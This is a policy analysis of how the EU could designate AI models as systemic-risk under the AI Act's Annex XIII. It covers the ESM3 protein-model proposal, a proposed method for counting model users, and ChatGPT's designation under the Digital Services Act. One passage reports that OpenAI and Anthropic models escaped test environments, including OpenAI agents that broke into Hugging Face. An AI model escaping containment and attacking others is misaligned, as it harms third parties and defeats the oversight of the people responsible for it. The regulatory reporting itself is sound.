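The Commission could probably amend Annex XIII by delegated act to presume that a model with, say, 20 million registered end-users has a high market impact. The phone model would then meet the presumption. But delegated acts cannot change the essential elements of a law, as Carey notes, so the model's provider could still argue that an annex cannot bring in models that the Act's definition of systemic risk leaves out.

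The Commission's separate power to change the thresholds in Article 51 is no easier to use for this purpose. Article 51(3) allows changes so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency. A threshold based on user numbers would fit that aim poorly, even though recital 111 mentions them. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 3(65) or Article 51(1)(b) to settle the matter without waiting for a court.

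## How the designation power has been used up to December 2026

The Commission has been able to designate models under Annex XIII since 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models took effect. No designation was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission did not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, and no qualified alert from the scientific panel had become public.

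The evidence for this is limited news coverage and a few Commission web pages, which are an incomplete record. The panel could have sent the AI Office an alert that neither announced. A designation would be harder to keep secret, because the provider would have new duties and might go to court. But outsiders cannot rule one out without the official list, and the Act sets no deadline for publishing it.

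| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin, and the Commission can designate models |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the scientific panel |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August 2026 (probable date) | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October 2026 | The panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
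| 6 November 2026 | The AI Office sends more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 November 2026 | The panel holds its second regular meeting |

### The scientific panel

Providers had duties for ten months before there was a panel to send alerts. The Commission invited applications from June to September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and appointed 60 experts in June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in universities. The list of members in CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

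According to The Brussels Times, the panel's remit includes model classification, so its members can advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class even without a formal alert. Article 90 of the Act lets the panel issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4), which governs designation under Annex XIII, mentions only the first ground. A panel that wanted a model designated for its reach would therefore have a stronger case if it named a specific harm, because having 40 million accounts is not in itself a risk.

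So far the panel has worked mainly on incidents in which AI models escaped human control. At the November meeting, its members discussed what to work on first, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The topics were evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Reach was not a separate topic, but it is relevant to manipulation because a model with more users can influence more people. The Commission also invited members to propose other topics.

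### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

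Accounts also differ on who received which questions. A Commission spokesman, quoted by MLex, said that more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that security questions went to some developers of "the most advanced" models, while copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. The two statements are consistent if most of the companies received only the copyright questions. Virkkunen did not name any recipients at the time, but in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them, according to a news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

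The security questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of these accounts mentions a question about how many users a model has.

Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which models count as systemic-risk models, though it has not published it. It could have formed that view without designating any model, because providers must notify it when a model passes the compute threshold. The European Commission says they do so through EU SEND, a confidential document-exchange system.

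Companies must answer the requests, but those that don't respond do not risk an immediate fine because, according to Euractiv, the Commission would first send another request. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

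### Harm from models still in testing

The AI Office sent a second round of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November, after models from both companies had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The panel helped write the questions, which covered every containment breach, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

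The matter had probably not gone beyond requests for information by 9 November, when Virkkunen described opening investigations as a possible later step. Some press reports nevertheless call it an investigation, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen also told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

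The companies could dispute whether the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some legal experts argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

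A model that escapes before its release has no registered users, so criteria (f) and (g) of Annex XIII would count against designating it. If the Commission adopted the same view of "impact" in designation decisions, it could still cite an attack as evidence of a model's impact, even if the model had no customers. This is only an inference from an unnamed official's remark about a different question. The Commission also had no obvious need to designate the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are almost certainly above the compute threshold.

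### The Digital Omnibus and Annex XIII

The Digital Omnibus does not appear to have changed the designation criteria. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's summary of the main amendments, mentions no change to Annex XIII. The summary is weaker evidence than the regulation itself, but it would probably have included a new user threshold or a change to the 10,000 figure.

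The Omnibus strengthened enforcement by giving the AI Office inspection powers and the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. It also made the AI Office solely responsible for certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Supervising these systems could help the AI Office learn more about how people use some models, but not models that reach people through other companies' products.

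Another change could eventually help show where models are used. Article 25 now requires written agreements between providers of high-risk AI systems and the suppliers of the models, tools and components in them. These contracts would link specific models to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. But the duties for the first group of high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, and Legal 500 does not mention any duty to send the contracts to the AI Office.

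There is no clear sign that the Commission plans a delegated act on Annex XIII. The best evidence of its intentions is still an internal note from February 2026, which listed "systemic-risk criteria" among the Commission's lower priorities. Without such an act, the Commission would have to decide what counts as a registered business user during its first case.

### The proposal to designate ESM3

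The most detailed public argument for designating a particular model is *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026). They argue that ESM3, which designs proteins, could help someone develop a biological weapon, and that its provider should have to assess and reduce this risk. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model at present, and propose designation as one way to change that.

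ESM3 works with three properties of a protein: its amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape, and its biological function. A user enters what is known and leaves the rest blank. For example, a researcher could supply part of a sequence and some keywords for the desired function. ESM3 predicts the missing parts and returns a full sequence or a set of atomic coordinates. The researcher can then change the input and try again, testing thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

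ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, which is free for academic research. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger two only through an online service that filters requests for safety. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version because a malicious user could most easily copy it and run it privately.

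#### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

The Commission can only designate a model that is general-purpose, so Qureshi and colleagues start with the definition in Article 3(63). They think ESM3 can clearly be built into other systems, because other software can use its predictions to rank or screen proteins. To show that it is general, they rely mainly on recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should be considered to display significant generality. (In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data.) They also point out that ESM3 performs several tasks, such as generating new sequences, predicting structures and identifying what a protein does.

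However, all these tasks are in protein biology, and the Act does not specify whether a model can be general within one field. The examples in recital 99 suggest that it cannot, since they concern text, audio, images and video.

The Commission's guidelines are a bigger obstacle, because their 10^23 FLOP indicator includes a language test. The Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of data gives such a wide range of abilities. The guidelines also list models trained to model weather patterns or "physical systems" among those that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 fails the language test if "language" means human language. They want the Commission to read generality more broadly, which it could do because the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment.

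ESM3's smallest version may also fail the compute test. The paper reports that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. But the Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifteenth of the 10^23 indicator. Reaching 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP would have required training on about 127 trillion tokens. The reported figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or more if that version was trained on the data more than once.

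This makes it hard for the Commission to choose which version to designate. The smallest is the easiest to misuse, but it would probably meet neither part of the general-purpose indicator. The largest meets the compute part and is likely to perform better on hard tasks, but EvolutionaryScale controls access to it.

#### How the proposal uses Annex XIII

Qureshi and colleagues base the proposed designation of ESM3 on the type of data the model handles and its state-of-the-art ability in protein design. They do not go through the Annex XIII criteria one by one.

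| Annex XIII criterion | What the paper says about ESM3 | Role in the case for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion | Supports generality only |
| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens | None |
| (c) Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold | An obstacle to overcome |
| (d) Types of input and output | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Central |
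| (e) Benchmarks and abilities | State of the art in protein design | Central |
| (f) Business users | No figure | None |
| (g) Registered end-users | No figure | None |

Their best textual argument is criterion (d), because the Annex lists biological sequences as an example of a specialised input or output. The drafters evidently expected the Commission to consider models that work with such data. The criterion also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of data, which suggests that the Commission could compare ESM3 with other biological models rather than with chatbots. But chatbots can process biological sequences too, so the Annex's example does not prove that a model trained only on proteins is general-purpose.

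Qureshi and colleagues' argument does not rely on either user criterion. They worry that the smallest version of ESM3 is easy to obtain because the wrong person might download it. A single capable group could cause a disaster with a model that has only a few hundred users. If 10,000 biotechnology companies registered to use ESM3, the Commission could presume that it had a high impact on the EU market. But this would not show that ESM3 was a general-purpose model, which is the hardest part of the case for designation to establish.

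They also base the designation on high-impact capabilities rather than on an equivalent impact, so their proposal works even if Article 51 is read narrowly, so that reach alone is not enough. It leaves open whether the Commission could designate an ordinary model because many people use it.

#### How strong the case is

The claim that ESM3 increases the risk of biological attack rests on a seven-step model of an attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. Small improvements at several steps can add up. If each of the seven steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed 0.8% of the time. A tool that raised the chance to 60% at four of the steps would double the total to 1.6%.

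But nobody has measured how much ESM3 improves any of these chances. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and experimentally untested. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection. The Commission would need better evidence, such as a controlled study of whether people with laboratory training get further with ESM3 than without it.

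The evidence that ESM3 is at the frontier is also thin, because the paper relies on the 2024 scientific article that introduced the model. A designation would need a comparison with the best biological models available when the Commission decides.

EvolutionaryScale could also object that Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, though the paper does not discuss this. The free academic version seems closest to qualifying. However, the paper describes both non-commercial and commercial licences, so the company might struggle to show that research was the model's only purpose.

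Designation might come too late for the smallest version. Its provider could stop offering downloads but could not recall the copies people already have. Designation would be more useful for future releases, because the provider would have to assess the risk of each new systemic-risk model.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, but prefer to combine it with new guidelines that remove or loosen the language requirement. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. User numbers would then matter for many more products. For example, a transcription model with 10,000 registered business users could become a candidate for designation even though it does only one thing.

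### What a first designation would probably rest on

The ESM3 proposal and the AI Office's early priorities both suggest that a first designation would be based on a model's capabilities, mainly under criteria (d) and (e). The Commission has so far concentrated on cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons, where the danger depends more on what a model can do than on how many people use it. Evidence of capabilities is also easier for the AI Office to collect, because it can test a model itself but depends on other companies for user numbers.

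User numbers would be more useful in a mixed case, such as a distilled model that uses a tenth of the threshold compute but matches leading models on many benchmarks and serves 20 million people in the EU. The Commission could use criterion (e) to show that the model's capabilities are equivalent, and criterion (g) to explain why it chose this model before a similar one with few users.

The AI Office would first have to obtain the user numbers. Mondaq describes requests under Article 91 as a way to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but a provider below the compute threshold has no Article 55 duties until the Commission designates its model. The provider could therefore object that a question about its user accounts has nothing to do with compliance. Article 91(3) is a better legal basis because it allows requests for information that the scientific panel needs for its work, which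 includes advising on classification. The panel would have to justify the request, and the Commission would have to explain which users to count.

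## A proposal for counting a model's users

Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider how many businesses and people use a model, but doesn't specify how to count them. The most detailed proposal so far appears to be *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, which Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy, Debora Nozza and Joaquin Vanschoren wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They suggest that companies report every month how many people use each general-purpose model, and that the regulator add up the reported numbers.

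The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 as one of six reports by outside experts. The European Commission expects the reports to inform its work on the Act, but they express their authors' own views. Little has been published in response to the study. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) is a short notice of all six reports. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the proposal without assessing it, and attributes it to "the European Commission's researchers", which makes it sound more official than it is. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no detailed critique of the method, and no sign that the Commission had adopted it.

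### How small biases could add up

Röttger and colleagues consider only risks that arise because many people use one particular model. Chatbots influence what information people see and how it is framed. The effect on any one person is small and gradual, but across millions of users it could change what a society believes. Even a model that is not at the frontier could, for example, argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or give misleading answers about climate change.

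They concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so these harms are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. But they consider the risks from reach far more certain and describe them as "almost certainly materialising right now", through ordinary use and without malicious intent. By contrast, experts disagree about how likely an AI-assisted biological attack is.

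That is a strong claim, and they cite no research on whether biased models change people's beliefs. Later experiments support part of it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with only 12 billion parameters made posts more favourable to every topic in the main test except atheism.

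Models from different developers showed largely similar biases, which is a problem for a method that counts each model's users separately. Five similar models with 1 million users each could influence public opinion about as much as one model with 5 million, but a threshold of 3 million would cover only the model with 5 million. Röttger and colleagues focus on single models because the Act regulates models individually.

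Biases can also push in different directions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models, tested on political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, moved their answers towards the political views users had stated. If a model nudges a million left-wing users to the left and a million right-wing users equally far to the right, average opinion stays the same while the two groups move apart. Wide use would still matter, but the harm would be division rather than a shift in one direction.

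It is less clear how much a slanted answer changes people's minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), agreement with a misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4 among people who received no warning about bias. That effect is large, but it comes from a conversation about a specific false belief rather than a faint slant in everyday answers. Warning people that the model was biased against their own political side weakened the effect, so people may resist a bias they know about.

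On this account of harm, the harm grows steadily with the number of users. If a bias changes the mind of one user in 500, it changes 200 minds among 100,000 users and 6,000 among 3 million. No particular number of users stands out as a cutoff, so any threshold is a policy choice.

Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Commission should use reach at all. Doing so would put duties on more providers and could draw attention away from dangerous capabilities. Regulators would need staff who can judge social bias as well as cyber risks, and some governments regard bias as a political matter, not a technical safety issue. The EU's code of practice for providers was still a draft when they wrote. The final version, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and treats growth with a model's reach as only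 a "contributing" characteristic.

### Whom to count, and who reports

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it input and it responds. This includes a person who types a question into a chatbot and a developer whose software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a connection that lets one program use another). It excludes people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter.

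Any company that makes a model available to users would file the reports, whether or not it developed the model. Röttger and colleagues call all these companies "providers", but many are not providers under the Act, so "hosts" is a clearer word. Amazon, for instance, hosts Anthropic's Claude models on its cloud platform. Having hosts count users would solve much of the problem with cloud resale and open-weight models, whose developers may not know who their users are. It would also cover private hosts, such as a company that runs a model for its own employees.

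Each month, a host would report up to three numbers for each general-purpose model:

- registered users who sent it more than N requests through a user interface, such as a website or app;
- IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that sent it more than N requests through an interface without registration;
- API users who sent it more than N requests.

The regulator would then add the numbers from all hosts:

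reach = Σ (registered users + IP addresses + API users).

Röttger and colleagues would count the people who use a model rather than everyone who has access to it. They do not fix N, but they would set it above one, so that a person who tries a model once does not count, and low enough to include casual users.

The API figure alone would often be far too low, because one API account can power an app with millions of users, so the company running the app would have to report as well. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists a model's number of end-users among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it too counts people who use the model through an AI system built on it.

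### Two thresholds

A reporting threshold would exempt small hosts from reporting. It would apply to a host's total users across all its general-purpose models, so that a company could tell with little analysis whether it had to report. Röttger and colleagues expect a threshold in the thousands of users, which they think would require hundreds of hosts to report. They prefer this to a threshold based on revenue or staff, since a small company can have many users. A host that passed the threshold would have to keep reporting until it showed that its user count had fallen below the threshold.

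The other threshold would apply to a model's total users across all hosts and determine when its reach becomes relevant to systemic risk. The proposal suggests a number in the millions, so that only the most widely used models reach it. It predicts that use will be very unequal, with a few models serving many millions of people and many others serving few.

The proposal cannot be more precise because nobody outside the companies knows how many people use each model, least of all in the EU. Reporting would therefore start several months before the final thresholds are set. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that covered, say, 90% of use or the 100 largest hosts.

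Röttger and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what would happen to a model that passed the higher threshold. In most places they treat reach as one factor among several, which fits Annex XIII, but elsewhere they call the threshold a "trigger" and describe assigning systemic-risk status based on reach. They also want to know each month whether a model has dropped below the threshold, although the Act lets a provider request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation. Monthly figures would be useful evidence for such a request, but a model's status would not change from month to month.

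### Whether the Act allows the reporting

Röttger and colleagues say they do not address whether the Act permits the reporting they propose. This is a serious gap because their whole method depends on that reporting being permitted.

Article 91 lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed and set a deadline. These requirements suit a request about a particular case better than a permanent monthly duty. Many of the hosts are also not providers under the Act, so a cloud company that only offers another company's model could object that Article 91 does not apply to it. The Commission could ask hosts to report voluntarily, but the total would then leave out those that declined.

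The practical obstacles look smaller. Röttger and colleagues think most hosts already track their users, and a host could upload its monthly figures as a spreadsheet. OpenAI has already reported under the Digital Services Act that ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. That figure covers a service rather than a model.

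### Why not use downloads, searches or surveys?

Röttger and colleagues reject public data as a way for the regulator to avoid the legal problem. They argue that downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Google searches for a model's name, and mentions in the news and on social media measure popularity, not how many people use a model in a given month. A download count does not fall when people stop using a model, and models that cannot be downloaded have no such count. The figures are also hard to restrict to the EU, and a company could easily manipulate some of them.

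The proposal also rejects surveys. People may know that they use ChatGPT, but few know which model answers them, and the Act classifies models. A survey would also need a large, representative sample in every member state about once a month.

The point about cost is weaker than the point about identifying models. Designations last at least six months, so an annual survey might be enough. A survey would be a poor way to count a model's users, but it could show how many people use two services that run on the same model, which hosts' reports cannot.

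### A model with 5 million users that fails the business test

Suppose people in the EU use a model in three ways. Its developer's chatbot has 3 million registered users, all private individuals. The developer also provides API accounts to 8,000 businesses. One of these businesses runs a language-learning app on the model, and the app has 2 million registered users of its own. Each of these users and businesses sends more than N requests a month.

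| | Röttger and colleagues' total | Registered business users |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 3,000,000 | 0 |
| Business API accounts, including the app company's | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Users of the app | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Total | 5,008,000 | 8,000 |
| Threshold | Not set, probably in the millions | 10,000 |

The model reaches about 5 million users. If each API account counts as one registered business user, a term the Act does not define, the model is 2,000 business users short of the number needed for the presumption in Annex XIII(f). The Commission could still cite the model's end-users under criterion (g).

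Suppose another model has 12,000 business accounts with one user each, and no other users. It meets the presumption with a reach of 12,000, about 1/400 of the first model's.

### Is double counting negligible?

The total of 5,008,000 counts accounts, so it includes some people more than once. Röttger and colleagues name three ways this can happen: a person may use the same model through two hosts, a person may use both the same host's interface and its API, and an API account that powers an app is counted on top of the app's users. They judge the overall effect negligible but give no figures.

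They are right about the API accounts. The app company's account adds one to a total of 5 million. Even if all 8,000 API accounts belonged to people who also used the chatbot, the overcount would be only 0.16% of the total.

Overlap between the chatbot and the app could matter much more:

| Share of app users who also use the chatbot | Different people | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,808,000 | 4% |
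| 50% | 4,008,000 | 25% |
| 100% | 3,008,000 | 66% |

An overlap of half is plausible, because people who use one AI product are probably more likely than others to use a second. The error also grows as more products use the same model. If ten apps each had 500,000 users drawn from the same million people, the method would give a total of 5 million users when there were at most 1 million.

Counting users by IP address adds another error. A person who uses a chatbot without registering may be counted twice if they use it both at home and on a phone. If 1 million of the chatbot's 3 million users were counted twice, the total would be 4 million. The count can also be too low, because everyone in an office may share one address.

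Whether the overlap between user groups matters depends on where the Commission sets the threshold. With a threshold of 1 million, the example model passes regardless of the overlap. With a threshold of 4.5 million, it passes if a tenth of the app's users also use the chatbot, but should fall short if half of them do. The Commission could therefore work with a range. When the counts come from registered accounts with one person each, the number of people is at least the largest single count and at most the sum of the counts, so here it lies between 3 million and 5,008,000. A model whose lower figure passes the threshold needs no further analysis.

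### Who goes missing from the total

Undercounting could be just as large. If the app company did not report, perhaps because it disputed that it had to, the total would fall by 40%, to 3,008,000. The developer could not count the missing users itself, because it sees only one API account for them.

The count could also miss many users of small hosts. Suppose the reporting threshold is 5,000 users, and 400 of the other API accounts each power an app with 4,000 users. None of those companies reports, so the total leaves out 1.6 million app users. The omission is small if a few large hosts serve most people, as Röttger and colleagues expect, but a model that developers mainly build into specialised products could reach most of its users through small hosts.

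The method also excludes people who run a model privately for their own use, on the assumption that there are too few of them to matter. That assumption is reasonable for hobbyists who download open-weight models, but less so when a manufacturer installs a small model on millions of phones. If the model runs entirely on the phone, no host receives the requests, so there may be no log from which to count users.

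The count also depends on what the Commission treats as one model. Röttger and colleagues give a dated release of GPT-4o as an example of what to count. If a developer has three such releases in use, each with 1 million users who don't use the others, no release reaches a threshold of 2 million. If the Commission's guidelines treat the three as one model, that model has 3 million users. In practice, many people probably switch between releases during a month, so adding up the users of each release would count those people more than once.

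### People who never use the model

The method excludes people who encounter a model's output without using the model. Röttger and colleagues argue that counting them would put every internet user within reach of every major model and make the measure useless for regulation. That is a good practical reason, but it fits badly with their account of harm, which is largely about public debate. If 200 journalists at a news agency write with the help of a biased model, they add 200 to the count, even if 10 million people read their articles.

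Tsirtsis and colleagues show how such effects could spread through a social network. In their mathematical model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they see their contacts express, and an AI system edits what the contacts express. Suppose opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), everyone starts at 0.5, and people give their original opinion a weight of 20%. The AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.7, so a single edit turns 0.5 into 0.52. But readers adjust to the edited posts and then write more favourable posts themselves, which the AI edits again. Opinions settle where

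x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.7),

so x is about 0.557. The final shift is almost three times as large as the shift from one edit.

If only one person in ten used the editing tool, and everyone read a representative mix of posts, opinions would settle at about 0.508. The change is small, but it would affect users and non-users equally, so a count of direct users would include only a tenth of the people affected. These figures depend on the chosen weights, and real people do not update their opinions by a fixed formula.

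The same research also shows why counting everyone exposed to a model would not be enough. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the model Grok writes background to users' posts. On abortion, Grok's text agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to a single instruction from X. Only that feature's readers were exposed to the bias, not everyone who used Grok.

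### A power grid counts the same as a classroom

Röttger and colleagues also leave the settings in which people use a model outside their scope. They acknowledge that a model may pose systemic risk when used in infrastructure, health care or the financial system, and call this an "alternative conception" of reach.

Suppose 40 control-room operators use a model to decide how to reroute electricity for 3 million people. The operators add 40 to the model's reach, the same as 40 pupils who use it for homework. A hospital group's 600 doctors who rely on the model to check prescriptions add 600, however many patients they treat. A bank that screens millions of payments through one API account might add only one. In each case, an error repeated across many decisions could do serious harm while the model had far fewer than a million users.

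A higher count would not reveal these uses either, because Röttger and colleagues assume that the regulator knows nothing about what people ask a model to do. Hosts could report which sectors their business customers work in without reading any messages, but the proposal does not include this.

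## ChatGPT's designation by user numbers under the Digital Services Act

The monthly reports that Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models do not exist yet. But the Digital Services Act already requires online search engines and platforms to publish their user numbers at least every six months. On 31 August 2026 the Commission relied on such numbers to designate ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to PPC Land (2026), only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were previously in this class, which carries extra duties.

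The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that all three services had declared at least that many. OpenAI's count covers only ChatGPT search, and it has grown quickly. The earliest figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the next two from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) and Search Engine Journal, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

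| OpenAI's count | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The 159.1 million figure was the latest when the Commission made its decision. According to PPC Land, the Commission lists it as OpenAI's own number and does not endorse the method behind it.

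Some of the growth may come from changes to the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI has fully integrated search into ChatGPT. A person who never chose to use search could therefore be counted because ChatGPT looked something up.

### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

OpenAI's user figure for ChatGPT was far above the threshold by October 2025, but the designation took another ten months. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe. The figure was not in doubt, but the threshold applies only to online platforms and search engines, and the Commission had difficulty deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is.

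The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission reasoned that because ChatGPT answers users' queries "including by searching the web", it is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition.

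The words "in any format" support the Commission's classification, since both a written answer and a list of links are formats. It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an "intermediary". Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Press before the designation, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the law's three main categories, which cover companies that transmit, temporarily store or host information. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it does more than pass on what others have published. A legal challenge would be more likely to succeed against the classification than against the user count, which is more than three times the threshold.

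The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead, but that category is for services where users share content with the public. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would also have suggested that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content, for which platforms have some protection from liability.

Stan, citing Politico, reports that the designation may not cover most ChatGPT conversations. If a user asks who is standing in a local election, the answer should be covered, but the reply may not be if the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though it could contain the same false claim about a candidate.

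Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's new investigative powers also cover these systems. Even so, the Commission has designated other services for one of their functions, such as Snapchat for social networking and not for messaging, and WhatsApp because its Channels feature had 51.7 million users.

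### What OpenAI must do, and how ChatGPT could leave the class

OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Unlike systemic risks under the AI Act, they need not be specific to high-impact capabilities. If ChatGPT gave millions of people wrong information about how to vote, OpenAI would have to address the risk even if a much weaker model could make the same mistake.

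An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data to study the risks. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of the advertisements it began showing European users in August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Enforcement can be slow. The Commission took two years after designating the online marketplace Temu to fine it €200 million for failing to assess its risks.

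The new duties begin four months after notification. The Commission gives the deadline as "by January 2027", and The Brussels Times gives it as the end of December 2026. These are probably the same deadline, since four months after 31 August is 31 December.

The Commission can revoke ChatGPT search's designation if the service stays below 45 million monthly EU users for a whole year, according to Search Engine Journal. To fall below that threshold from its latest figure, it would have to lose more than 140 million users, about three-quarters of the total. Smaller designated services are more likely to lose the designation. The Commission ended the designation of the pornography site Stripchat in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later.

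### How this differs from designating a model

The Digital Services Act designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, so OpenAI's duties would continue even if it replaced every underlying model. A designation under Annex XIII of the AI Act would apply to one model and would not pass to a successor trained from scratch, even if all the users moved to it.

User numbers have a stronger legal effect under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act. Once the Commission has decided that a service is a search engine, 45 million users are enough to designate it, and the Commission need not show that the service is unusually capable or harmful. Under the AI Act, only two of the seven designation criteria concern user numbers, and providers do not have to publish those numbers.

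The Digital Services Act counts the people who use a service and has no separate threshold for businesses, so 300 employees using ChatGPT at one company could add 300 users to OpenAI's count rather than one.

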